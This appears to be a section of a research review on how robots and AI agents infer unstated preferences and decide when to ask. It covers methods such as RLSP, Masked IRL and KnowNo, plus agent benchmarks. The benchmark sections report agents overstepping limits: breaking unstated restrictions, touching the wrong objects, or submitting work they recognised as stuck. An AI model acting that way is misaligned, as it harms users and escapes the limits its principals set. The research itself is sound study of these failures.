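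## Can missing preferences be inferred without asking the user?

A panel can reveal a disagreement about glass only if the designers think to show it a glass vessel. Once a robot is in a home, it has another source of evidence, because the residents have already arranged the home to suit themselves. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) developed a way to use this evidence in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*.

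In the main example in "Preferences Implicit in the State of the World", Alice asks a household robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase in its path. Alice has been walking through the room for some time, and the vase is still intact. If she didn't care about it, she would probably have knocked it over by now. The robot can infer that she has been walking around the vase, and do the same.

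### Reasoning backwards from an intact vase

Suppose Alice has crossed the room n times, and each time she could walk through the vase or round it. If she cares about the vase, she always goes round. If she doesn't, she picks either route with equal probability, so the vase survives with probability 0.5ⁿ. A robot that starts out thinking both cases equally likely then concludes

P(Alice cares | the vase is intact) = 1 / (1 + 0.5ⁿ)

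This is 67% after one crossing, 89% after three and 99.9% after ten. A carpet gives no such evidence, because it looks the same whether or not Alice likes walking on it.

The general version replaces the two routes with everything Alice might have done:

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(τ | θ)

Here s₀ is the state in which the robot finds the room, θ is the list of weights in Alice's reward, and the sum runs over every past τ that ends in s₀. The usual model of human error gives the probability of each past.

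Inverse reinforcement learning normally starts from recorded behaviour. Here the robot has only a snapshot, so the algorithm, called Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), has to infer the behaviour. It starts with a guess at the weights θ, considers the pasts that could have led to the present state, and works out how each would change the guess if it were a real demonstration. It then updates the guess by the average of these changes, counting likelier pasts more heavily, and repeats. The robot then multiplies the stated task's weights by a number λ, which sets how much the request counts, and adds the inferred weights.

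### Five small worlds

Shah and colleagues tested RLSP in grid worlds where the stated reward left something out. A robot that followed only the stated reward failed in all five cases below. The researchers also tested two penalties for side effects. One applies to any change in the features. The other, relative reachability, applies when the robot makes situations harder to reach than if it had done nothing.

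| What the stated reward left out | Penalise any change | Relative reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not breaking a vase on Alice's usual route | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Not breaking a moving toy train | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Collecting apples in a basket | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Putting a new battery in the train | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Not breaking a vase far from Alice's route | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

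The robot that penalised any change broke the toy train immediately, because a broken train stays where it is. RLSP put no weight on the train's position, since no particular position helped explain the observed state.

In the apple world, the stated reward was zero, and the only clue to the task was that the basket now held two apples. In the battery world, Alice had started with two batteries and now had one, and the train was running. RLSP inferred both that she wanted the train to run and that she disliked batteries, because the evidence hardly distinguishes between these explanations. The robot still behaved correctly, but it might not in a home where Alice kept spare batteries for a torch.

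RLSP failed with the distant vase because Alice would not have broken it on any sensible route to her goal, whether or not she cared about it, so the intact vase was not evidence of her preference. The robot did avoid this vase when it was not given Alice's starting point. This was partly because RLSP then included trips that Alice never made, on which the vase would have been in her way, and so counted the intact vase as evidence that she cared.

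### What the robot has to know already

The calculation requires a model of how the world works, which the researchers supplied. A robot can't tell whether someone took care to keep a vase intact unless it knows that vases break underfoot and don't mend themselves, and it can't learn those facts from a single snapshot. The researchers also wrote the list of features, which included the number of broken vases, so the robot could already represent the preference that the stated reward left out.

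The robot must also assume how long Alice has been acting. If it assumes too short a time, almost any goal could explain what it sees, so it learns little. If it assumes too long a time, it still learns what to leave alone, because a vase that has survived longer is stronger evidence of care. But it underestimates what Alice wants done. For example, if she has collected two apples and the robot assumes she had 100 steps to do it, it infers that she doesn't want apples very much. In these tests, a robot with a wrong assumption at worst did about as well as it would have with the stated reward alone. Shah and colleagues caution that this may not hold outside grid worlds, because people make long plans and a robot may see only part of one.

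The weight λ is also hard to set. The inferred reward usually favours leaving things as they are, while a request usually asks for a change. The researchers tuned λ in each comparison against the true reward, which a robot in a home would not have. They suggest that the robot could instead tell Alice when the two conflict and ask what she wants. They also doubt that a robot should always act on an inferred task, since it might start picking apples when Alice has asked for something else.

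If the mug owner hangs the ceramic mugs by the kettle and keeps the glass vessels with the tumblers, that may be because the owner thinks of them as different things, or because the glass ones don't fit on the hooks. RLSP could weigh these explanations only if its designers had listed material and storage place as features and modelled why people store things where they do.

### What a language model expects people to care about

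A language model has no information about this particular kitchen, but it has learned from a huge amount of text about what people do with mugs, vases and stoves. Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions*, used this knowledge to decide what a robot should see. Their method has three steps:

1. Software turns the camera image into a list of objects and their properties.
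2. GPT-4 reads the request and answers yes or no for each type of object and each colour or texture, according to whether the target could have it.
3. An image editor sets the pixels of matching objects to one and all the others to zero.

For "something that can hold water", the relevant objects were pans, bowls and containers of any colour. The robot then learns from demonstrations in which it sees only the simplified images. It never receives the request, because the images already reflect it.

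The researchers compared this with ordinary imitation learning on 13 simulated tasks, using 10 to 50 demonstrations for each. The simplified images led to higher average success at every number of demonstrations. Eighteen people also chose the relevant features, both from scratch and by correcting GPT-4's list. Choosing from scratch took them significantly longer, and the corrected lists produced policies about as good as the uncorrected ones.

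That last result doesn't show that personal corrections are unnecessary. Three of the researchers decided which objects counted as correct in the test, so a participant's unusual but sincere choice could only have lowered the score. Peng and colleagues recommend keeping a person involved when the task depends on individual preferences.

If asked whether the target of "get my mug" could be glass, a language model would sensibly answer yes. The editor would then set the pixels of both glass and ceramic mugs to one, making the two materials look identical to the policy. Even if the owner demonstrated walking past the glass mug a hundred times, the policy could not learn why. The researchers also tested a version that gives the policy the original image along with the simplified one. This version also handled changed colours and distractors better than ordinary imitation, so a robot can benefit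 from GPT-4's advice without losing information about the material.

### Explaining a change in behaviour

In *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction*, Peng, Bobu and colleagues (2024) try to infer preferences that the request leaves out. Their method looks for two demonstrations of the same request that clearly differ, even though the original method would highlight the same features in both scenes. Something the user didn't mention must then have caused the difference. GPT-4 receives a list of what the scenes share and how they differ, proposes preferences that could explain the change, and gives each a confidence score. The robot adopts the most likely preference and asks GPT-4 again which features matter.

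In one demonstration, a person remotely steered a real robot to throw away a can, walking the robot straight over a shirt on the floor but round a drill. From the preference "avoid electronics", the robot learned to go round a laptop it had not seen in training and to walk over a pair of trousers.

The simulated results were less conclusive. The researchers tested nine preferences that they assumed people generally hold, such as keeping away from a hot stove. The method tended to do better than the alternatives, but the difference was significant for only four of the nine. They tested each policy on just five scenes, so some of the other differences may also be real.

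For the mug owner, the method needs one demonstration with a ceramic mug on the table and another with a glass vessel there. If the owner takes the ceramic mug but goes to the shelf instead of taking the glass vessel, GPT-4 might suggest that the owner prefers ceramic or avoids fragile objects. Both explanations fit, but a robot that adopted the second might later refuse to fetch a thin china mug. Such explanations are harder to tell apart because the method uses only the fact that behaviour changed, not how it changed.

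The version with contrastive explanations, described earlier, does compare the runs themselves. If several features are missing, Peng and colleagues expect this version to find them one at a time over repeated rounds.

### A mask that the data can overrule

*Masked IRL* uses a language model's judgement to influence training instead of to filter what the robot sees. The robot is an arm that hands over a mug of coffee. Its state consists of 19 numbers: twelve for the position and rotation of the robot's hand, three for the position of a person, three for the position of a laptop, and one for the height of the table.

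For each demonstration and its instruction, GPT-4o writes a mask m, a list of 19 ones and zeros. A one marks a number as relevant to the instruction. For "stay away from the laptop", a correct mask keeps the positions of the hand and the laptop. The simplest way to use the mask would be to replace every irrelevant number with zero, but a single mistake would then destroy information the robot needs. The method instead adds a second term to the training loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce:

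J = L_IRL + λ L_mask

L_mask = average of Σⱼ (1 − mⱼ) |r(s⁽ʲ⁾) − r(s)|, summed over the states of a run

L_IRL measures how badly the learned reward r explains the demonstrations. In the second term, s⁽ʲ⁾ is the state s with random noise added to its j-th number. The term is large when noise in a supposedly irrelevant number changes the reward.

Suppose the instruction concerns only the laptop, but the learned reward includes 0.5 times one coordinate of the person's position. Noise of 0.4 in that coordinate changes the reward by 0.2, which adds 0.2 to the sum. With λ = 10, the value used in simulation, this adds 2 to that state's contribution to the loss. The same noise in the laptop's position adds nothing, because 1 − m is zero for the laptop. Training therefore shrinks the 0.5 weight unless the person's position makes the demonstrations much easier to explain.

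The researchers created 242 simulated preferences by making each of five features attractive, unattractive or irrelevant, excluding the case where all five were irrelevant. They measured how often the learned reward picked the better of two runs. With GPT-4o's masks, the method matched or beat a version that received the instruction without a mask. That version needed 4.7 times as many demonstrations to do as well, a figure the paper gives as an average in one place and a maximum in another. Setting irrelevant numbers to zero worked with perfect masks but poorly with GPT-4o's, especially as the number of demonstrations grew.

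The method also handles instructions such as "stay away", which don't name an object. GPT-5 compares the demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points and suggests what the person meant. Its suggestions included the right instruction 76.4% of the time. The quality of the resulting masks varied:

| Instruction used for the mask | Share of the numbers kept that were relevant | Share of the relevant numbers that were kept |
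|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 53.1% | 91.0% |
| Clarified by GPT-5 | 70.5% | 88.2% |
| Clear from the start | 78.9% | 100% |

Clarification removed many irrelevant numbers, but it did not help the masks keep the relevant ones, which matters more for hidden preferences. The masks kept slightly fewer relevant numbers after clarification, though the drop is within the margin of error.

Two experts gave 1,200 demonstrations on a real robot arm, covering 50 preferences. The robot then used the learned reward to choose from a fixed set of runs. With GPT-4o's masks, the gap between its choices and the best available run was 44.8% smaller than without a mask. Choosing from a fixed set is an easier test than Tien and colleagues' because the robot cannot invent strange behaviour that scores well on a faulty reward.

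These experiments also tested preferences that the user had at least partly put into words. The main instructions described the features that mattered, and the ambiguous ones left out either the object or what to do about it. Suppose instead that an owner says only "keep the cup upright" but avoids the laptop in every demonstration. A mask based on the instruction would mark the laptop as irrelevant, and training would make the reward less sensitive to it. The demonstrations would have the opposite effect, so the system could still learn the preference, but not if the laptop's position had been set to zero. Neither approach could account for the mug's material, because it isn't among the 19 numbers.

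### Looking more closely before deciding

A robot may also know which details usually matter but be unable to see them. *Toward Grounded Commonsense Reasoning* (Kwon, Hu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot tidying a desk with a Lego sports car on it. Most people would put away a toddler's toy but leave an elaborate model on display, and a bag may hide the part of the car that shows which it is.

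In one method, GPT-4 reads a list of the objects on a desk and writes a question about each, such as whether a toy car is made of Lego. It also picks the most useful of five camera angles. The robot takes a close-up from that angle, and a vision-language model answers the question from the photograph. These steps can repeat before GPT-4 chooses among several ways to tidy the object.

The researchers tested this on photographs of 308 objects from 70 real desks, counters and tables. Five people judged the best way to tidy each object, and the most popular answer counted as correct. The method was 27.7% more accurate than one that asked no questions. But it was only 6% more accurate than a version that asked the same kind of question about the original photograph, and that difference was not statistically significant, so most of the benefit seems to have come from asking the right questions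 rather than from the close-ups. In a test with a robot arm and 11 objects, it beat that version by 18%. The researchers had chosen those objects so that the right action would be obvious to most people.

A close-up could establish that the vessel on the table is glass, but not whether its owner minds.

### The owner who isn't typical

The main objection to relying on a language model is that its guesses favour the typical person, or at least the person typical of its training text. Peng and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that text from the internet is biased and doesn't represent human preferences globally. Most people asking for a mug would accept a glass one, so a filter that ignores material will usually be right, but it will miss the hidden preference of the owner who calls glass vessels cups. The language-model filter in Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying has the same weakness.

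The experiments mostly cannot show how serious this is, because they count the typical answer as correct. In the tidying study, though, the five judges agreed only 67% of the time, and a person who could see every photograph still often missed the most popular answer. Kwon and colleagues suspect that there was sometimes no single right way to tidy an object, partly because people differ over things like what counts as dirty.

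The condition of a home is more personal evidence, since an owner's unusual preferences show in how the kitchen is arranged. But in a shared home it mainly reflects whoever does most of the arranging. If one person puts every vessel on the same shelf, the robot can't tell from the shelf that another calls half of them cups. Shah and colleagues suggest modelling a room as the work of several people with different goals, and looking for the preferences they share. That would help protect the vase, but it would discard any preference that only one resident holds.

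### Guesses as a starting point

The usual reply is that a typical guess doesn't have to be the last word. Kwon and colleagues argue that a good prior, meaning a sensible starting belief, reduces how much a person has to specify later. Whether this rescues the unusual owner depends on how strong the prior is. Suppose an owner excludes glass and says so whenever the robot asks, and the robot assumes that each answer is right nine times in ten:

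| Robot's initial probability that the owner excludes glass | After one answer | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 5% | 32% | 81% | 97% |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 7.5% | 42% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With a prior of 5%, this owner has to give about one extra answer. Filtering out material is equivalent to giving it a prior of zero, which no number of answers can change. A very small prior is nearly as bad in practice, because a robot that picks the most informative question will ask about something else. The expected information from the first question is 0.53 bits with a prior of 50%, 0.12 bits with 5% and 0.003 bits with 0.1%.

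Some evidence supports the reply. When people corrected GPT-4's list of features, they finished sooner than when they wrote their own. In *Masked IRL*, GPT-4o's mistakes did far less harm with the soft mask than with deletion. Merker and colleagues built an informed prior partly from a language model's judgements, and it led to better rewards after the same number of questions. But these tests used preferences that researchers had assigned or that most people would share.

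The most direct test came from the preference-conditioned method, which asks the user when GPT-4's confidence scores are too evenly spread. For example, the robot would go ahead if the scores were 0.9 and 0.1, but would ask a question if four options scored equally. Twelve people described their preferences, such as a favourite food or which dish to serve it on, and the researchers scored the robot against features each person had chosen. Policies that used the answers did significantly better than the original language-guided method, which ignores hidden preferences and was the strongest of the methods that didn't ask. Guessing a personal preference therefore seems to have worked no better than ignoring it.

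Kwon and colleagues ran a pilot on eight tidying questions that both their method and a person had got wrong in the same way. Adding information about personal preferences improved accuracy by an average of 86%. Because they chose questions where the typical answer had already failed, the result shows that knowing preferences can correct a bad guess, but not how often a robot would need to know them.

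Both tests also started from cases where a personal preference was likely to matter. A language model can infer from words like "favourite" that people differ, and GPT-4's scores were more evenly spread on those tasks. "Get my mug" contains no such cue. A language model could be 99% confident that a mug may be made of glass and be right about how most people use the word, even if one owner in 20 disagrees. Designers who had shown a glass vessel to enough prospective owners could set the prior to 5% themselves, regardless of the language model's score.

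## When should a system ask instead of assuming?

If one owner in 20 excludes glass, a robot that asks all 20 about their mugs will bother 19 of them for nothing, while a robot that asks nobody will disappoint one. Under decision theory, the robot should ask when the expected loss it would avoid outweighs the inconvenience of asking.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that the owner will reject a glass mug, and the penalty is 10 for a wrong fetch and 2 for a question. Bringing the glass mug without asking has an expected penalty of 0.3 × 10 = 3, which is more than 2, so the robot should ask. If the chance of rejection is only 5%, the expected penalty is 0.5 and the robot should bring the mug. The break-even chance is 2/10, or 20%.

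The break-even chance falls as mistakes become more serious. If a toddler is nearby and a wrong choice carries a penalty of 1,000, the robot should ask whenever the chance of a mistake is above 0.2%. Sometimes a third option is better than either asking or guessing. If any owner would accept a ceramic mug, and the longer walk to fetch it carries a penalty of only 1, the robot should fetch that mug.

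### When the answers or the probabilities are wrong

The calculation so far assumes that the owner's answer is always right. But the owner may mishear the question or answer without thinking. Suppose that withholding a glass mug from an owner who would have accepted it also costs 10. With a 30% chance of rejection, the cost of asking depends on how reliable the answers are:

| Share of answers that are right | Cost of the question | Average cost of remaining mistakes | Total |
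|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 90% | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 80% | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 70% | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Acting without asking carries a loss of 3, so asking stops being worthwhile once one answer in ten is wrong. If answers are only 70% accurate, they are useless, because hearing the owner say "no glass" raises the chance of rejection from 30% to only 50%, which is not enough for the robot to change its plan.

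The robot's own probabilities can also be wrong. If it puts the chance of rejection at 5% when the true figure is 30%, it will act, and the average penalty per fetch will be 1 higher than if it had asked. If it makes the opposite error, it will ask when acting would have carried an average penalty of only 0.5, which is 1.5 less than the penalty for asking. An owner can easily notice needless questions and complain about them, but a missing question is harder to notice because nothing looks wrong until the robot arrives with the wrong mug.

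### Methods that decide when to ask

Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, built a version of this rule for robots that ask while they work. The robot first trains on many tasks, each with a different reward function. For each one it learns Q(a), the long-run reward it can expect after taking action a in its current state. Once at work, it doesn't know which reward function its user holds, so it keeps a probability for each. At every step it considers asking the user to choose between two actions, and calculates

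value of a question = Σ P(answer) × max E[Q(a) | answer] − max E[Q(a)]

The sum runs over the two possible answers, and each maximum is over the robot's actions. The first term is the expected reward if the robot hears the answer before choosing an action, and the second is the expected reward if it chooses now. (The formula printed in the paper takes the maximum before averaging over the reward functions. That would make every question worth zero, so the version here follows the paper's description in words.) The robot asks the most valuable question if it is worth more than a threshold c. In the mug example, a reliable answer raises the expected reward from −3 to 0, so the question is worth 3 and passes a threshold of 2.

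The method allows for mistaken answers with the same kind of model of human error as in earlier sections.

Myers and colleagues tested this with 22 people in a driving simulation. Participants had preferences about speed and lane, and the car could ask, for example, whether to slow down behind another car or overtake it on the right. Among participants who cared most about speed, the car's average speed differed from their preferred speed by 7.9%, compared with 14.7% for a car that asked whenever it was uncertain about the value of its best action and 11.3% for one that asked at random times.

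On average, the car that asked when uncertain asked 10.3 questions and repeated the same question in consecutive steps 8.5 times. The car that calculated the value of its questions asked 8.2 and never repeated one. Uncertainty alone therefore doesn't justify a question, because the answer may not change what the system does.

The threshold c should represent the burden a question places on the user, but Myers and colleagues chose it to produce a suitable number of questions. They also assumed that the user could answer at once, which is doubtful in city traffic. The robot can only ask about differences between the reward functions it trained on. If all of those treat glass and ceramic alike, a question about glass has a calculated value of zero.

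*Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) presents KnowNo, a method that sets a target success rate instead of assigning a penalty to each mistake. A language model scores several possible next actions, and KnowNo uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique, to decide which to keep. Suppose the designers want to be right 90% of the time and have 99 practice tasks with known answers. They set a cut-off so that the correct action scores at or above it in at least 90 of those tasks. In a new task, the robot keeps every action that meets the cut-off. It acts if only one remains and asks for help if there are several.

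With a cut-off of 0.25, the system would ask if the glass vessel scored 0.7 and the ceramic mug 0.3, because both scores exceed the cut-off. It would not ask if they scored 0.9 and 0.1. In simulations and on real robots, KnowNo reached the chosen success rates with 10–24% less human help than methods that don't guarantee a success rate.

The guarantee holds only if the person answers faithfully and the new tasks resemble the practice ones. It is also an average over tasks, so if 5% of owners exclude glass, a robot could bring all of them the wrong object and still be right 95% of the time.

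Both methods choose among existing options. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023) introduces GATE, in which a language model interviews the user with free-form questions. These questions could raise a feature nobody had listed, such as a mug's material. The paper claims only initial evidence that these interviews are sometimes more accurate and take less effort than asking people to label examples or write a prompt. GATE uses simple prompting to choose its questions, and the paper suggests adding an explicit measure of uncertainty.

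A more recent approach puts the decision about whether to ask into the prompt. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) prompts the agent to rate its uncertainty about the request from 0 to 1 before each action. A rating of 0.5 means that the user probably has a specific preference they did not state. If the rating reaches a threshold, the agent must ask. This method is easy to add to an existing agent, but the rating is unreliable if the model's judgement is poor, and a fixed threshold is the same for choosing a mug as for using the stove, where a wrong guess could do more harm.

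### What agents do when details are missing

Researchers have tested this judgement mostly on software agents, by removing details from tasks and giving the agent a way to ask for them. An early example, *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), used shortened descriptions of 500 software problems. The models tested, which are now out of date, rarely asked questions unless the prompt required them to. When questions were required, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with full descriptions, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54% of its own.

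Later models ask more often, but unevenly. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, removed one or two details from each task and let agents question a simulated user who had the original request. A task counted as a success if at least one of three attempts worked:

| Task and model | Full request | Details missing, no questions | Details missing, questions allowed | Attempts with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
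| Tool use, Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% |
| Tool use, GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
| Code repair, GPT-5.2 | 88% | 69% | 91% | 81% |
| Code repair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96% | 79% | 79% | 11% |

Answers clearly helped when the agents asked for them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely asked during code repair, but it did better without answers than GPT-5.2 did, so it may have worked out some of the missing details from the code.

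We can't infer much about ordinary requests from the size of the drop. Pu and colleagues kept only the tool-use tasks that Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and one other model had already solved, so the baseline is 100%. They also made sure that half of the altered tasks were ones that agents had always failed without the missing detail.

How often an agent asks also seems to depend on the test. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) used some of the same altered office tasks and found that GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. Pu and colleagues had found rates of 87%, 79% and 32% on their selection of these tasks. When GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.5 did ask, their first question came on average 43% and 50% of the way through the work, by which point an agent may have done a lot of work based on a wrong guess.

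Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, made the test harder by putting three to five gaps in each task. For example, a database query asks for "quick pit stops" but doesn't define how quick. The agent has to close every gap to pass:

| Task and model | Passed with full information | Passed when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries, GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% |
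| Database queries, Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% |
| Software, GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% |
| Software, Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% |

The pass rates understate how often the agents noticed a gap. An agent with an independent 80% chance of closing each of four gaps would close all four only 41% of the time. But even in the best result in the last column, the agent failed to mention nearly 40% of the gaps.

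The GPT models tended to fail by proceeding confidently on a wrong belief. In 45% of one class of Claude's failures, Claude recognised in its written reasoning that it was stuck but submitted the work anyway, so noticing a gap and acting on it seem to be separate skills.

Trinh and colleagues found that training helped a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, ask better questions and pass more tasks. The model received a reward of 0.3 for each question that addressed a gap in the task and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question. It received a further reward at the end based on the share of gaps it had found. Training on database queries also helped with software tasks. However, the reward relied on a list of gaps that the researchers had planted, and no such list exists for a real request.

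### Limits that the request leaves out

An agent has an obvious reason to ask when a request doesn't specify what to produce, but it can finish the job without noticing that the request left out a restriction. An omitted restriction most closely resembles a hidden preference.

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared these cases in 20,160 runs of five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3. The models ran in four harnesses, the programs that supply a model with context and run its tools. Each of the 48 tasks had limits on what the agent could do or access, and the researchers checked the same limits whether or not the request mentioned them.

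| What was missing | Finished the task | Respected the limits | Did both | Did both, if questions had led to full information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| The goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context, such as which data to use | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| The limits | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

The last column is an estimate, because nobody answered the agents' questions. For each run in which an agent asked a question, Huang and colleagues substituted that agent's average result on the complete request. The estimate for missing limits is so low because the agents hardly ever asked about them. They asked in only about one run in 25, assuming those runs would have succeeded about as often as usual.

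These agents may not have been careless, since someone who has never heard of a rule against opening a file has little reason to ask about it. When the request mentioned the limits but left their scope unclear, the share of runs that stayed within them rose from 4.7% to 46.6%. An incomplete hint can therefore help a lot, but an owner who hasn't thought about glass won't mention it.

The harness also affected how often agents asked. Agents in the NullClaw harness asked in 26.6% of runs with an incomplete request, compared with 8.5–10.7% in the other three. A developer may therefore be able to change this rate without retraining the model.

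The decision rule also implies that an agent should ask more readily when a mistake would do more damage. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, tested this with 69 kinds of software maintenance task, such as deleting old branches of a project. They varied how clearly the request described the action, how precisely it identified the target, and whether a mistake would affect a contained system or a shared one. Agents acted on the wrong object much more often when the target was vague, but signs of higher stakes made them only slightly less willing to act. Across five combinations of model and harness, the agent touched the wrong object or went further than necessary in 55.8–67.8% of the runs in which it acted.

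Ji and colleagues turned off the confirmation prompts that some of these products normally show, so the figures reflect the agents' own judgement, not how the products perform with every safeguard on.

### What developers tell their models to do

OpenAI and Anthropic publish rules for how their models should treat unstated wishes. Under the 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, a model should consider the intent behind an instruction as well as its literal wording. If a request is unclear, the model should weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the burden of asking the user. It should usually attempt the task and state its assumptions, unless the consequences of a wrong assumption would be too serious.

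Under the constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026, Claude should read requests neither too literally nor too liberally, attend to the user's unstated standards, and ask when there is real ambiguity. In long autonomous tasks, where waiting for a person can waste a lot of time, Claude should look for ways to keep working, such as making its choices clear and reversible. It should be especially careful just before a destructive action, when pausing to confirm is most likely to be worth the delay.

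These rules are close to the calculation at the start of this section. A reversible choice is a good alternative to a question because a wrong guess does less harm if it can be undone. But the rules depend on the model's estimates of how likely and how serious a mistake is, and results from Huang and colleagues and from Ji and colleagues suggest that recent agents often make these estimates badly.

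### Questions that tire the user

If a robot asks about the material, colour and size of every mug, answering it soon takes more effort than fetching the mug. Agents can, to some extent, ask less when the user is busy. Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was sitting beside it waiting for questions or that the user was a busy executive. It asked the waiting user 266 questions and the executive 124. Answers raised its average score for partial progress by 25.6 points with the waiting user and 16.7 with the executive. The extra 142 questions therefore added about 9 points, roughly half as much per question as the first 124.

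Asking too many questions can also do harm. *Asking What Matters* (2026) warns that the answers to unnecessary questions can fill an agent's context with irrelevant information and cancel out the benefit of the useful questions.

Tired users may also stop reading the questions. Ji and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 93% of permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, since most of the proposed actions may have been fine. But if the mug owner says yes to everything, the robot loses 2 by asking and still loses 3 on average to wrong fetches. Asking less often could make the remaining answers more reliable and save the user time.

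### Questions the user cannot answer

A user may also not know the answer. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a shop owner whose checkout keeps timing out and who asks an agent to make it retry the payment. The payment records show that most of the timed-out orders went through, so a simple retry would charge customers twice. The owner doesn't know this, so asking them "is there anything else I should consider?" would not reveal it.

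Liu and colleagues examined 100 real conversations between users and coding agents. In 56% of them, the first instruction left out something that later proved necessary. The project contained enough information to infer 52% of the useful requirements that users added later.

They then built 64 tasks in which the simulated user was unaware of most of the requirements, but the agent could discover all of them from the code, records or experiments. Eight leading models did far worse with the user's partial instruction than with a complete one, even though they could ask questions. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, met every requirement on its first attempt in 64.1% of tasks with the complete instruction and 10.9% with the partial one. Feedback helped, but the agents often fixed the problem the user reported without finding the rule behind it.

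In such cases, the agent should investigate before it asks. Investigating helps less with personal preferences, because no payment record shows whether an owner minds glass. The owner may not have thought about it either, but can probably decide when the robot holds up the vessel and says, "This one is glass. Is that all right?" The pilot study by Peng and colleagues suggests that a general question, such as which features matter, would work much less well.

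### Gaps that nobody suspects

These rules don't help if the system has no reason to think something is missing. Trinh and colleagues tested how much agents can notice from the request alone. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps in the database tasks when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description. Many gaps appeared only after the agent started work and found, for example, seven columns that could each hold the "overall" rating, so a system that asks all its questions at the start will miss those gaps.

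The wording of a request can also hide the fact that a detail is missing. Pu and colleagues found that replacing a detail with a vague phrase such as "the file" could be harder for agents to handle than deleting it, because the agents confidently picked a file. "Get my mug" has the same problem, since it sounds complete and the glass vessel seems to fit.

One remedy is to look broadly for possible questions, then filter out those that are redundant or irrelevant. *CONTRA* (2026) does this for coding agents, because methods that let the model decide whether to ask often miss necessary questions. With a limit of five questions, it balanced finding important questions and avoiding useless ones better than three other methods did, on agents built with four different models. A household robot could similarly list how the object in front of it differs from those in its training, then ask only about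 differences that might change what it should do.

Designers can also give the robot a prior of 5% that its owner excludes glass. For a single fetch, asking still isn't worthwhile, because the question has a penalty of 2 and an average benefit of only 0.5. But the answer also applies to later fetches, and some owners will accept the wrong mug without complaining. If the typical owner who excludes glass would accept the wrong mug at least five times, the benefit of asking once, when the robot is first switched on, would exceed the penalty.
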